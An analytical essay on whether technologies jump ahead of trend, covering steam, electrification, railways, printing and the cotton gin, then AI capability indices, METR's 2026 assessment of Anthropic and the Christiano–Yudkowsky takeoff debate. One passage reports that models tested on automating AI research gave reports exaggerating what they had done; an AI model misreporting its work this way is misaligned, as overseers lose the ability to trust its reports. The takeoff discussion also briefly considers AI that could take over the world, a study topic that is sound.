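Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg offered a reason for such delays in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). A general purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, is useful in much of the economy, keeps improving, and makes it worthwhile to invent other things that use it. These further inventions take time. Inventors may also invest too little, or wait for others to move first, because they do not receive all the benefits their work brings to other inventors. For example, a better electric motor makes it more profitable to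 design new machine tools, and better machine tools increase the demand for motors.

Steam power took decades to have a large effect on economic growth. Crafts (2004) estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam contributed little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after James Watt's improved engine of 1769.

The best-known case is the electrification of American factories. Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

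| Date | Stage of electrification in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Thomas Edison's first central power station opens in New York |
| About 1900 | Electric motors supply just under 5% of the power that drives factory machinery |
| About 1920 | Electric motors supply about half |
| 1919–1929 | Productivity growth in manufacturing is about 5 percentage points a year higher than in the previous decade |

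The productivity figure measures output per unit of labour and capital combined. David attributed about half of the acceleration to the growing use of electric motors. His estimate is based on a statistical association, and factories that bought motors may have been modernising in other ways too.

Steam-powered factories usually had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. Owners who first switched to electricity often just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. These changes often required a new factory, and many owners had good reason to keep using the old one until it wore out.

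Sudden improvements can produce gradual growth if they are adopted slowly. Suppose that electrification immediately doubles a factory's productivity from 100 to 200, and that the share of electrified factories rises from 5% to 50% in twenty years. Average productivity rises from 105 to 150, or about 1.8% a year.

David's figures also show that growth in an economic aggregate can speed up abruptly. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose from close to zero to around 5% a year, nearly forty years after the first power station.

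### What railways saved

The benefit of an invention also depends on what people would have used without it. Robert Fogel applied this idea to American railways in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He calculated what he called the social saving for 1890:

social saving = (cost of shipping without railways − cost with railways) × amount actually shipped

Without railways, Americans would have relied on rivers, canals and wagons. Fogel estimated that this would have cost them less than 5% of national output in 1890. If the economy was growing by about 4% a year, a loss of 5% would have set it back by about sixteen months.

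On its own terms, the formula overstates the saving, because people would have shipped less at higher prices. Suppose railways carry 100 tons at $1 a ton, and canals would have charged $1.50. The formula gives a saving of $50. But if only 60 of those tons were worth shipping at $1.50, railways brought a benefit of less than 50 cents on each of the other 40, so the true saving was under $50.

The main objection is that the formula leaves out what cheap transport made possible. A factory that can sell across the whole country may grow, specialise and cut its costs, and people may settle land they would otherwise have left alone. David made this kind of criticism in 1969, and later research suggests the omission could matter a great deal. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) used farmland values to estimate that national output would have been about 3% lower without railways, which is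 close to Fogel's result. But Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), also considered how railways expanded manufacturing in places where extra production was worth much more than it cost. They estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railways.

Estimates of the railroad's effect differ by a factor of five or more, even though it is one of the most studied inventions in history. Fogel's figure is reasonable for the direct saving on freight but probably too low for the total effect.

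### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg developed his press around 1439. European book output then doubled every 43 years (about 1.6% growth a year) instead of every 104 (0.7%). From 1500 to 1800, the new rate would multiply output by about 126, compared with seven at the old rate.

It is much harder to say whether output jumped. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates that output was 180 years ahead of its trend in 1500 and 138 years ahead in 1550. But the same method gives jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before the press. The figure for 1500 covers all books from the previous hundred years, so it includes decades before Gutenberg's press as well as after it. The medieval figures also rely on many corrections for lost manuscripts, and mostly reflect the growth of monasteries, universities and towns rather than better ways of copying.

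The evidence from prices is no clearer. There are only 32 English price quotes from before 1450. Printing probably counts as a jump only if the trend is measured from after an earlier fall in prices, which paper may have caused.

The cost of copying almost certainly fell abruptly for books with many readers. In 1483, the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins a section to print 1,025 copies of Plato's *Dialogues*. A scribe might have charged one florin a section for a single copy, about 341 times as much per copy. As with telegraph messages, the size of the improvement depends on the job. At the same charge, printing 30 copies would have cost a tenth as much as hiring a scribe, and printing three would have cost the same.

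The prices readers paid fell by much less. Dutch book prices fell about fivefold by 1485, and productivity in English book production rose about twentyfold over two centuries. AI Impacts wanted to measure pages produced per worker per hour, which might have shown a jump, but couldn't find early enough data.

Printing, one of the most important inventions of the millennium, also had little immediate effect on economic growth, so its importance would not have shown in national output. According to Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, printing put scribes out of work, but innovation before the Industrial Revolution wasn't powerful enough to make much difference to very low growth rates.

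### Whitney's cotton gin

Eli Whitney's cotton gin looks like a much larger advance when it is compared with cleaning cotton by hand, as in the usual account, than when it is compared with the best machine then available. Workers had needed hours to clean a pound of cotton by hand, and Whitney's machine could produce more than 50 pounds a day, according to *The Disaster of Innovation*, an article for history teachers. But people had used simpler gins for well over a thousand years, and American planters already had foot-powered gins that squeezed the fibre away from the seeds between rollers.

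AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. The best figure is for an improved version in 1795, which was 23 years ahead. Whitney's 1793 original was 25 years ahead if it was equally good, or 13 years ahead if it made only half of the progress. The data are second-hand or third-hand claims, dated by when the claims were made rather than when the machines were built.

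Pounds per day also leaves out much of what mattered to planters. Whitney's gin damaged the fibre, and textile makers complained. However, it could handle short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but hard to clean. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, yet foot gins stayed in use until the 1860s. This suggests Whitney's gin was much better for some planters and no better for others.

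American cotton output was already rising fast before Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin in 1793, and it followed about the same trend afterwards. AI Impacts treats this as evidence against a large jump in the value of ginning. Angela Lakwete, a historian of the gin, also emphasises continuity, and argues that the familiar story compresses two hundred years of cotton growing into one moment.

However, an unchanged trend doesn't show that the gin had little effect. The gin could have kept the trend going. Rapid growth is easier from a small base, and growth might have slowed in the 1790s if short-staple cotton had remained so hard to clean. To find out, we would need to know what planters would have done without the gin, which is Fogel's question again. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a 2026 conference abstract, also notes that very few historians have seriously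 studied the machine itself.

### Large jumps with little effect, and the reverse

Grace's impression is that an invention's fame is only loosely related to the size of its measured jump. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were both more than two centuries ahead of their trends, but the ship lost money and the gun was a poor weapon. The record-breaking balloon of 1784 was even further ahead but had no comparably large effect on transport or trade. Nuclear weapons had an enormous effect on politics, even though they didn't clearly produce explosions more cheaply.

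Printing, electricity and penicillin had large effects without a clear jump in the available figures. The effects may have come from years of faster growth, or from a gradual rise in the number of users. Or there may have been a jump in something that nobody recorded, such as the total burden of treatment for syphilis.

A jump is likely to have a large, quick effect only if many people care about the metric, can soon use the new technology, and have no good substitute. Transatlantic telegraphy met these conditions better than most advances in the AI Impacts collection, at least for short and urgent messages. People also disagree about whether AI will face delays like electricity's, but that is a separate question.

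### Surprise to specialists and surprise to everyone else

Gwern objected to Sempere's survey, arguing that a curve can look smooth to a few specialists while its consequences surprise everyone else. Gwern proposed asking instead whether other large groups felt abrupt effects, especially on how they made decisions.

Sempere replied that some of his cases already meet this test. Radar, for example, disrupted German decisions because German submarines became much less effective once Germany's enemies had it. He added that correcting any abrupt cases he had wrongly treated as gradual would only raise his count of big jumps.

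The radar example is a good one, but Sempere didn't apply the same test to all 50 technologies, and he may also have made mistakes in the opposite direction. Gwern's question is therefore still largely unanswered, though it is separate from whether the technology jumped ahead of its past trend.

To answer it, researchers would have to choose a group of people and an effect that mattered to them, then find out when the group expected that effect:

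surprise in years = date the group expected the effect − date it arrived

They would also need to know how long the group needed to respond. Suppose a canal company builds a lock that will take ten years to pay for itself, expecting no competition from railways for twenty years. The railway arrives in five years, fifteen years earlier than expected, and the company loses money on the lock. A carter on the same route might be just as surprised but able to sell his horses within a month.

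Old prices and contracts could supply some of the evidence. Canal shares should have fallen when investors first took railways seriously, and the price of land suited to short-staple cotton should have risen when buyers understood what Whitney's gin could do. If those prices moved gradually for years beforehand, traders would have seen the change coming, while an abrupt move would suggest they hadn't. Researchers would still need an estimate like Fogel's to show how large the effect was, since people can be very surprised by something minor.

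Prices reflect only the expectations of people who can buy and sell. The cotton boom expanded the trade in enslaved people within the United States and drove Indigenous people from their land in the South. The price of a plantation would not reflect either group's expectations.

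## Jumps and changes of pace in AI performance since 2012

No AI system since 2012 has been ten years ahead of schedule on a measure with a usable earlier trend. But the pace of improvement roughly doubled across the industry in 2024, and it seems to have doubled at the AI company Anthropic in late 2025.

The neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, which famously led researchers to adopt neural networks. But AI Impacts found no jump in error rates equal to ten years of progress at the earlier pace, just as it had found none in chess ratings. The contest had run only twice before, so the earlier trend was very short.

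### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single AI test, or benchmark, covers a narrow range of ability. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, so it can't be used to follow progress for long. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

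expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that have scores on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models have scores on both. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

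### A faster trend from 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up on four metrics. Two are the ECI and a similar index for mathematics. The third is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The fourth is an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

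The researchers tried eight curves on each metric, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added another observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve therefore couldn't rank best just by fitting past data closely.

On three of the metrics, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so performance both jumped and began growing faster. On any single metric, several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well.

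WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the tasks companies have recently trained them on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three metrics that accelerated draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

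Estimates of the speed-up vary. Epoch AI earlier found that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and that the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses a revised set of tasks, finds that the time horizon grew about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which is roughly twice as many doublings a year.

Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best earlier models. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was about 4.7 points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the best model was nearly three years ahead of the old trend, mostly because of the faster growth rather than the initial jump.

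The jump looks bigger if we count only models from OpenAI, which released the first reasoning models. The best score among them had risen by only about 2 points a year since GPT-4, and on that trend o1-mini was about 3.6 years early. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, and if its true score was at the bottom of its 90% range, o1-mini was 1.2 years early.

Public data show no further speed-up through the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the latest record in Epoch AI's data in June, with a score of 162.5. By mid-August the trend had reached 164.5, so the record was about seven weeks behind the trend, which is within the normal range. A new record of about 169 in early December would be on trend.

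### GPT-4's year in the lead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. It attributes this partly to fiercer competition, so a short lead now doesn't mean a model was a small advance.

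To measure GPT-4's jump in years, we need a trend from before its release, but the data for that period are poor. GPT-4 scored 126, while versions of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored between 113 and 118. If the original GPT-3.5 of March 2022 scored at the bottom of that range, GPT-4 gained about 13 points in a year. At 8 points a year, that gain would take about 20 months, so GPT-4 arrived about eight months early.

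Measuring progress by time horizon leads to a similar result. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 tasks that take four minutes. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, those three doublings would have taken 21 months, so GPT-4 came about nine months early.

Both rates include GPT-4, so the earlier trend was probably slower and the jump larger. If the earlier pace was 4 points a year, GPT-4 was 2.3 years early. For GPT-4 to have been ten years early, the pace would have to have been about 1.2 points a year.

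### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's graph of its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, the score rose from about 153 to about 161 between the two models. At the earlier trend of 15.7 points a year, that rise would have taken about six months, so the new model came about four months early.

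Anthropic's figures also show how much an estimate of a new growth rate can depend on a single model. The faster trend was 1.9 times as steep as the old one if it began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as steep if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with rivals. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Third, models might have learned general skills that make long tasks suddenly much easier. Fourth, AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd finds the first two most plausible. Anthropic credits human research but hasn't published the details.

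Todd also reports that outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, roughly on the industry's trend. These estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they aren't independent evidence, but they suggest that Mythos was more of a jump for Anthropic than for the whole field.

Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, returned to Anthropic's old trend. But it belonged to a smaller model class, and later models stayed above the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change, but that scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 times the old one fits quite well. On that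 reading, Mythos was a jump that also began a period of faster growth, as in many of the historical cases.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The unreleased scores come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

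METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

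METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. dprkay notes that METR's statement about compute may apply only to the steeper slope, in which case a large training run could still explain a one-time jump at Mythos.

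Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. If so, each company sped up once, and the industry's pace hasn't doubled a second time.

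Epoch AI's public scores fit this account reasonably well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. Including the next two months, when Anthropic's best score did not rise, lowers the second figure to 18. The industry's best score shows no similar acceleration in late 2025. But Epoch AI's data stop in August 2026 and leave out unreleased models, so they can't show whether Anthropic has since sped up progress across the whole frontier.

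Even METR's central estimate is far from a ten-year jump. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic gains 0.9 years on its old trend every year, so it would need about eleven years to get ten years ahead.

### Tests and proofs in mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, seems to show a much sharper change. The best score at launch was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

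Steady gains in ability can produce a rise like this without a jump. In the ECI formula, such gains add a constant amount each month to ln(score / (1 − score)). To get from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, that quantity has to rise by 0.475 a month. The score would then be 18% after three months, 48% after six, 79% after nine and 94% after twelve. Most of the gain would come between months three and nine, even though ability improved at a constant rate. The benchmark has no history before July 2025, so there is no earlier trend to compare the rise with.

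It's even harder to find a trend for the open problems that AI solved in 2026. They include the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859, and the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The number of famous problems solved by AI started from zero, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. Counting solutions by any method gives a longer record, but mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems between 2000 and 2025, which is too few to show a trend. The age of a problem doesn't help either, because it doesn't show when mathematicians would have solved it without AI.

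One of the results does have a natural metric. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best previous methods took time roughly proportional to n² for a list of n numbers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a proof, found by an Anthropic model, that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The exponent had not improved before, so by the usual calculation any improvement is infinitely many years early. Yet for a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent would cut the running time by less than 2%, even ignoring overheads. The result matters because many researchers had assumed that no such improvement was possible, which a measure in years of progress doesn't capture.

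### Why a ten-year jump is almost impossible

At 14 points a year, a model released two months after the last record would have to beat that record by about 144 points to be ten years ahead of the trend. That is more than the 108-point gap between the best and worst models that Epoch AI has scored since 2023.

Time horizons illustrate how large a ten-year jump in AI would have to be. At threefold growth a year, GPT-4 would have needed to complete tasks that take a person about 1,500 hours to be ten years ahead of the trend, but its actual horizon was four minutes. At tenfold growth a year, a ten-year jump from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 14 hours would mean completing tasks that take a person 16 million years.

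GPT-4's eightfold gain in time horizon was larger than the *Great Eastern*'s fivefold gain in weight. But the ship was about 400 years ahead of the past trend and GPT-4 was less than one year ahead, because ship sizes had been growing so slowly. The lack of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore only weak evidence that its progress has been smooth.

Doublings and standard deviations can distinguish the cases better. The doublings in the table are those beyond the time horizon's trend. The standard deviations come from Epoch AI's 90% prediction intervals, assuming roughly normal errors.

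| Model | Years ahead on an index | Standard deviations above trend | Extra doublings of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | about 0.7 | no earlier trend | 1.3 |
| o1, 2024 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Mythos Preview, 2026, Anthropic's index | 0.3 | about 1.9 | about 1 |
| Mythos Preview, 2026, converted to Epoch AI's index | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 1 |

The comparison for o1 uses the trend in ordinary models. It shows the clearest departure from trend on an index, but o1's time horizon of 40 minutes was only slightly ahead of trend. The figures for Mythos are the least certain. Todd inferred its time horizon of about 40 hours from its index score, because METR's longest task took 30 hours. The figure of 1.9 also assumes that Anthropic's index is as noisy as Epoch AI's.

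### Points without a natural unit

A more basic problem with every slope on these graphs is that index points have no natural unit. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the ECI and scores 150 now, because Epoch AI changed the scale. So it makes no sense to call one model 10% more capable than another. The distances between models also depend on the assumed S-shaped formula, and other formulas might fit the benchmarks about as well while stretching some parts of the scale. In addition, people write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the time, and a change in how they do so could make progress appear to speed up or slow down.

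The same difficulty arises with hours, though they seem a more natural unit. The time horizon rose from 40 minutes with o1 to three hours with GPT-5, and then to about 14 hours with Opus 4.6. The second gain is almost five times the first in hours, but both are 2.2 doublings. Nobody has shown which is the right measure of ability, so claims that AI is accelerating depend partly on the choice of scale.

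Rankings don't have this problem, because stretching the scale doesn't change which model scores highest. GPT-4 keeps its year-long lead whatever the size of a point. But the length of that lead depends on a close comparison, since Claude 3 Opus ended it by scoring a third of a point higher, when both scores were uncertain by several points.

Progress can also be measured on work that people actually want done. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Some of the gap may come from converting the ECI into time horizons,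 or from real tasks that nobody could complete. The gap is still a reason to doubt that a doubling of pace on benchmarks means a doubling on ordinary research work, and METR gives the same warning about its own estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

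## Whether past technologies are a fair guide to AI

The basic argument from history is that large jumps are uncommon and AI is a technology, so we shouldn't expect a large jump in AI without a specific reason. People dispute how uncommon jumps are and whether AI is enough like earlier technologies for their history to be a useful guide.

### The argument from base rates

AI Impacts made this argument in 2018, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and considered the base rate extremely low. It examined eleven reasons why AI might be an exception and found none compelling, but it called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

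One argument for expecting a jump in AI is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, which researchers could find in one step. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. But it conceded that the argument would be stronger if simple inventions turned out to often cause jumps.

By 2020, AI Impacts had found large, clear jumps in about a third of its trends. Grace explained that she had thought good cases were rare because they were hard to find, when in fact the team's searches hadn't been very effective. The higher the base rate, the less evidence specific to AI is needed to make a jump in AI plausible. Suppose some evidence is five times as likely if AI is going to jump as if it isn't. Someone who starts with a 2% probability of a jump (0.1% a year over twenty years) should move to about 9%, while someone who starts at 10% should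 move to about 36%.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano gave a different argument in a 2018 essay, based more on incentives than on counting cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, criticised the essay in 2021 and then debated it with him (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually almost as useful, so if many people want the technology, someone will build the worse version first. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he says, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much for a system that could transform the world but not take it over, because its owners would get six months of enormous profits.

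Christiano expects big leaps mainly where few people have been working. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which contained few new ideas but broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano replies that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, and that this one put Go programs only a few years ahead of the trend.

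AI Impacts makes a related point with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. If today's guns reach 100 metres a second, manufacturers will spend heavily to reach 500, until the new gun costs nearly a hundred times as much as the old one. Bullet speed jumps, but buyers get little more for their money. If this is right, value for money should improve more smoothly than technical performance. That roughly fits the little we know about the cost of the first atomic bombs.

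Christiano forecasts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%, so even his "slow" scenario is far faster than anything in modern economic history. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a faster scenario about a one-in-three chance. In one reconstruction of world output, there were two periods around the start of farming when output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long, though Christiano doubts those figures.

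### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have forerunners, but argues that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which was already almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it could. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times as large, they grow to about 22 billion.

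A tiny improvement in design can therefore make an enormous difference to output. How suddenly the difference appears depends on how long a generation takes. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number doubles every 693 generations. That takes less than a second if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but 58 years if it lasts a month. For AI that improves itself, the time each round of improvement takes matters as much as whether the process can sustain itself.

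Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build things. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expects them to produce useful intermediate systems that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replies that a small change made brains far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI researchers might find such a change too.

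The historical cases weakly support Christiano's answer, because jumps were more common in side features of products than in measures close to their main purpose. AI Impacts notes that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing inventions. Yudkowsky's example still shows that a large leap in generality is possible, which is all it needs to show, but a single case can't show how likely such a leap is in AI.

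Yudkowsky also objects that people can always find forerunners afterwards. He asks which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano replies that he is claiming earlier systems will be able to do practically the same thing less well, not that they will share most of the ideas. On his view, if one AI system could improve itself to a superhuman level in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have reached that level first. This claim is easier to test than one about shared ideas, because researchers can choose the task in advance.

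A commenter on *Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* objected that nuclear weapons are a convenient example to pick now that they exist. Someone in the nineteenth century could just as well have argued that everyone would get a jetpack or that travel to Mars would be routine. The bomb shows that huge jumps can happen, but anyone who uses it as a guide to AI also has to count the leaps that people imagined but that never happened.

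### What the two views predict

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky what he expected to see before the final leap. Yudkowsky said his more confident views were about what happens after AI has risen far beyond its present level. Christiano guessed that the value of Codex, a code-writing model OpenAI had recently released, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt forward in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

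Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how visibly early AI will affect the economy. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow institutions to keep world output on trend until some system is powerful enough to bypass them. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. He therefore thinks a powerful prototype could appear before its forerunners have earned much money. Christiano thinks that if that were right, such prototypes should have appeared in other fields too.

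This makes the evidence hard to score. In 2023, one advocate of gradual progress tried to score it using AI revenue. Suppose the fast view implies that AI's yearly revenue before takeoff could peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Reaching $1 billion rules out two of the six steps, which should count against the fast view by a factor of 1.5. Reaching $100 billion rules out four and raises the factor to three. An opponent replied that the fast view implies nothing about the revenue of ordinary AI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. This reply works only if the fast view allows ordinary AI to become enormously valuable before takeoff, and the more value it allows, the closer it comes to Christiano's view.

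Christiano and Yudkowsky's clearest bet was on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. AI systems from Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, which Yudkowsky had considered at least twice as likely as Christiano had. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should therefore have raised Yudkowsky's chance to at least 67%.

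But the bet was about how soon AI would succeed, and AI could have succeeded that soon through fast, smooth progress too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

### AI that speeds up its own research

AI might differ from past technologies, such as bridges, because an AI system might help to design its successor. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate everything else. Computers may be the closest historical case, because engineers have long used them to design better computers. Computing has improved very quickly since the 1940s, and its pace has changed, but it has had no obvious jumps equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. This is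 some evidence against feedback alone causing a leap in AI, though people remained an essential part of the loop in computing.

Christiano expects the feedback to be powerful but gradual. Suppose AI's abilities have been doubling every year, but each doubling now takes half as long as the last: 12 months, then six, then three. Five doublings would take about 23 months instead of 60, putting AI about three years ahead of its old trend. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within 24 months. A shortage of chips or some other limit would stop this first, but AI could still get many years ahead of its old trend without any single advance being a jump.

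Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is helping with research but doesn't show that it can take over the research. METR guessed in October that AI's help accounted for most of Anthropic's faster progress. The same month, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reported a harder test, which asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their reports exaggerated what they had done. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they already knew about the human method.

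So far, these results fit a gradual takeover of research by AI better than a sudden one. In another exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that people can measure how well AI advances AI without human help, and can therefore track the ability as it grows. Yudkowsky compared this to predicting humanity's effect on the climate by studying *Homo erectus*. If that comparison is right, a low score this year is weak evidence that next year's score will also be low.

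### Copying, thresholds, secrecy and investment

Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run many copies cheaply, because training takes much more computing power than running one copy and the hardware would already exist. AI Impacts points out that almost every product, especially software, costs far more to develop than to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Cheap copying therefore makes a jump more powerful but doesn't cause it. The United States needed years to build up a stock of nuclear bombs, while an equally abrupt advance in AI might face no such delay.

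Hidden thresholds are a better reason to expect jumps. Planes needed a certain range before they could cross the Atlantic. Similarly, AI might need to reach a minimum level at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it could be far better than people at most of those parts. AI Impacts replies that people can use AI for the parts it does well, as drivers already do with navigation. That makes the change more gradual, except where AI's skills are hard to combine with a person's, as with a computer's quick reactions and a human's steering.

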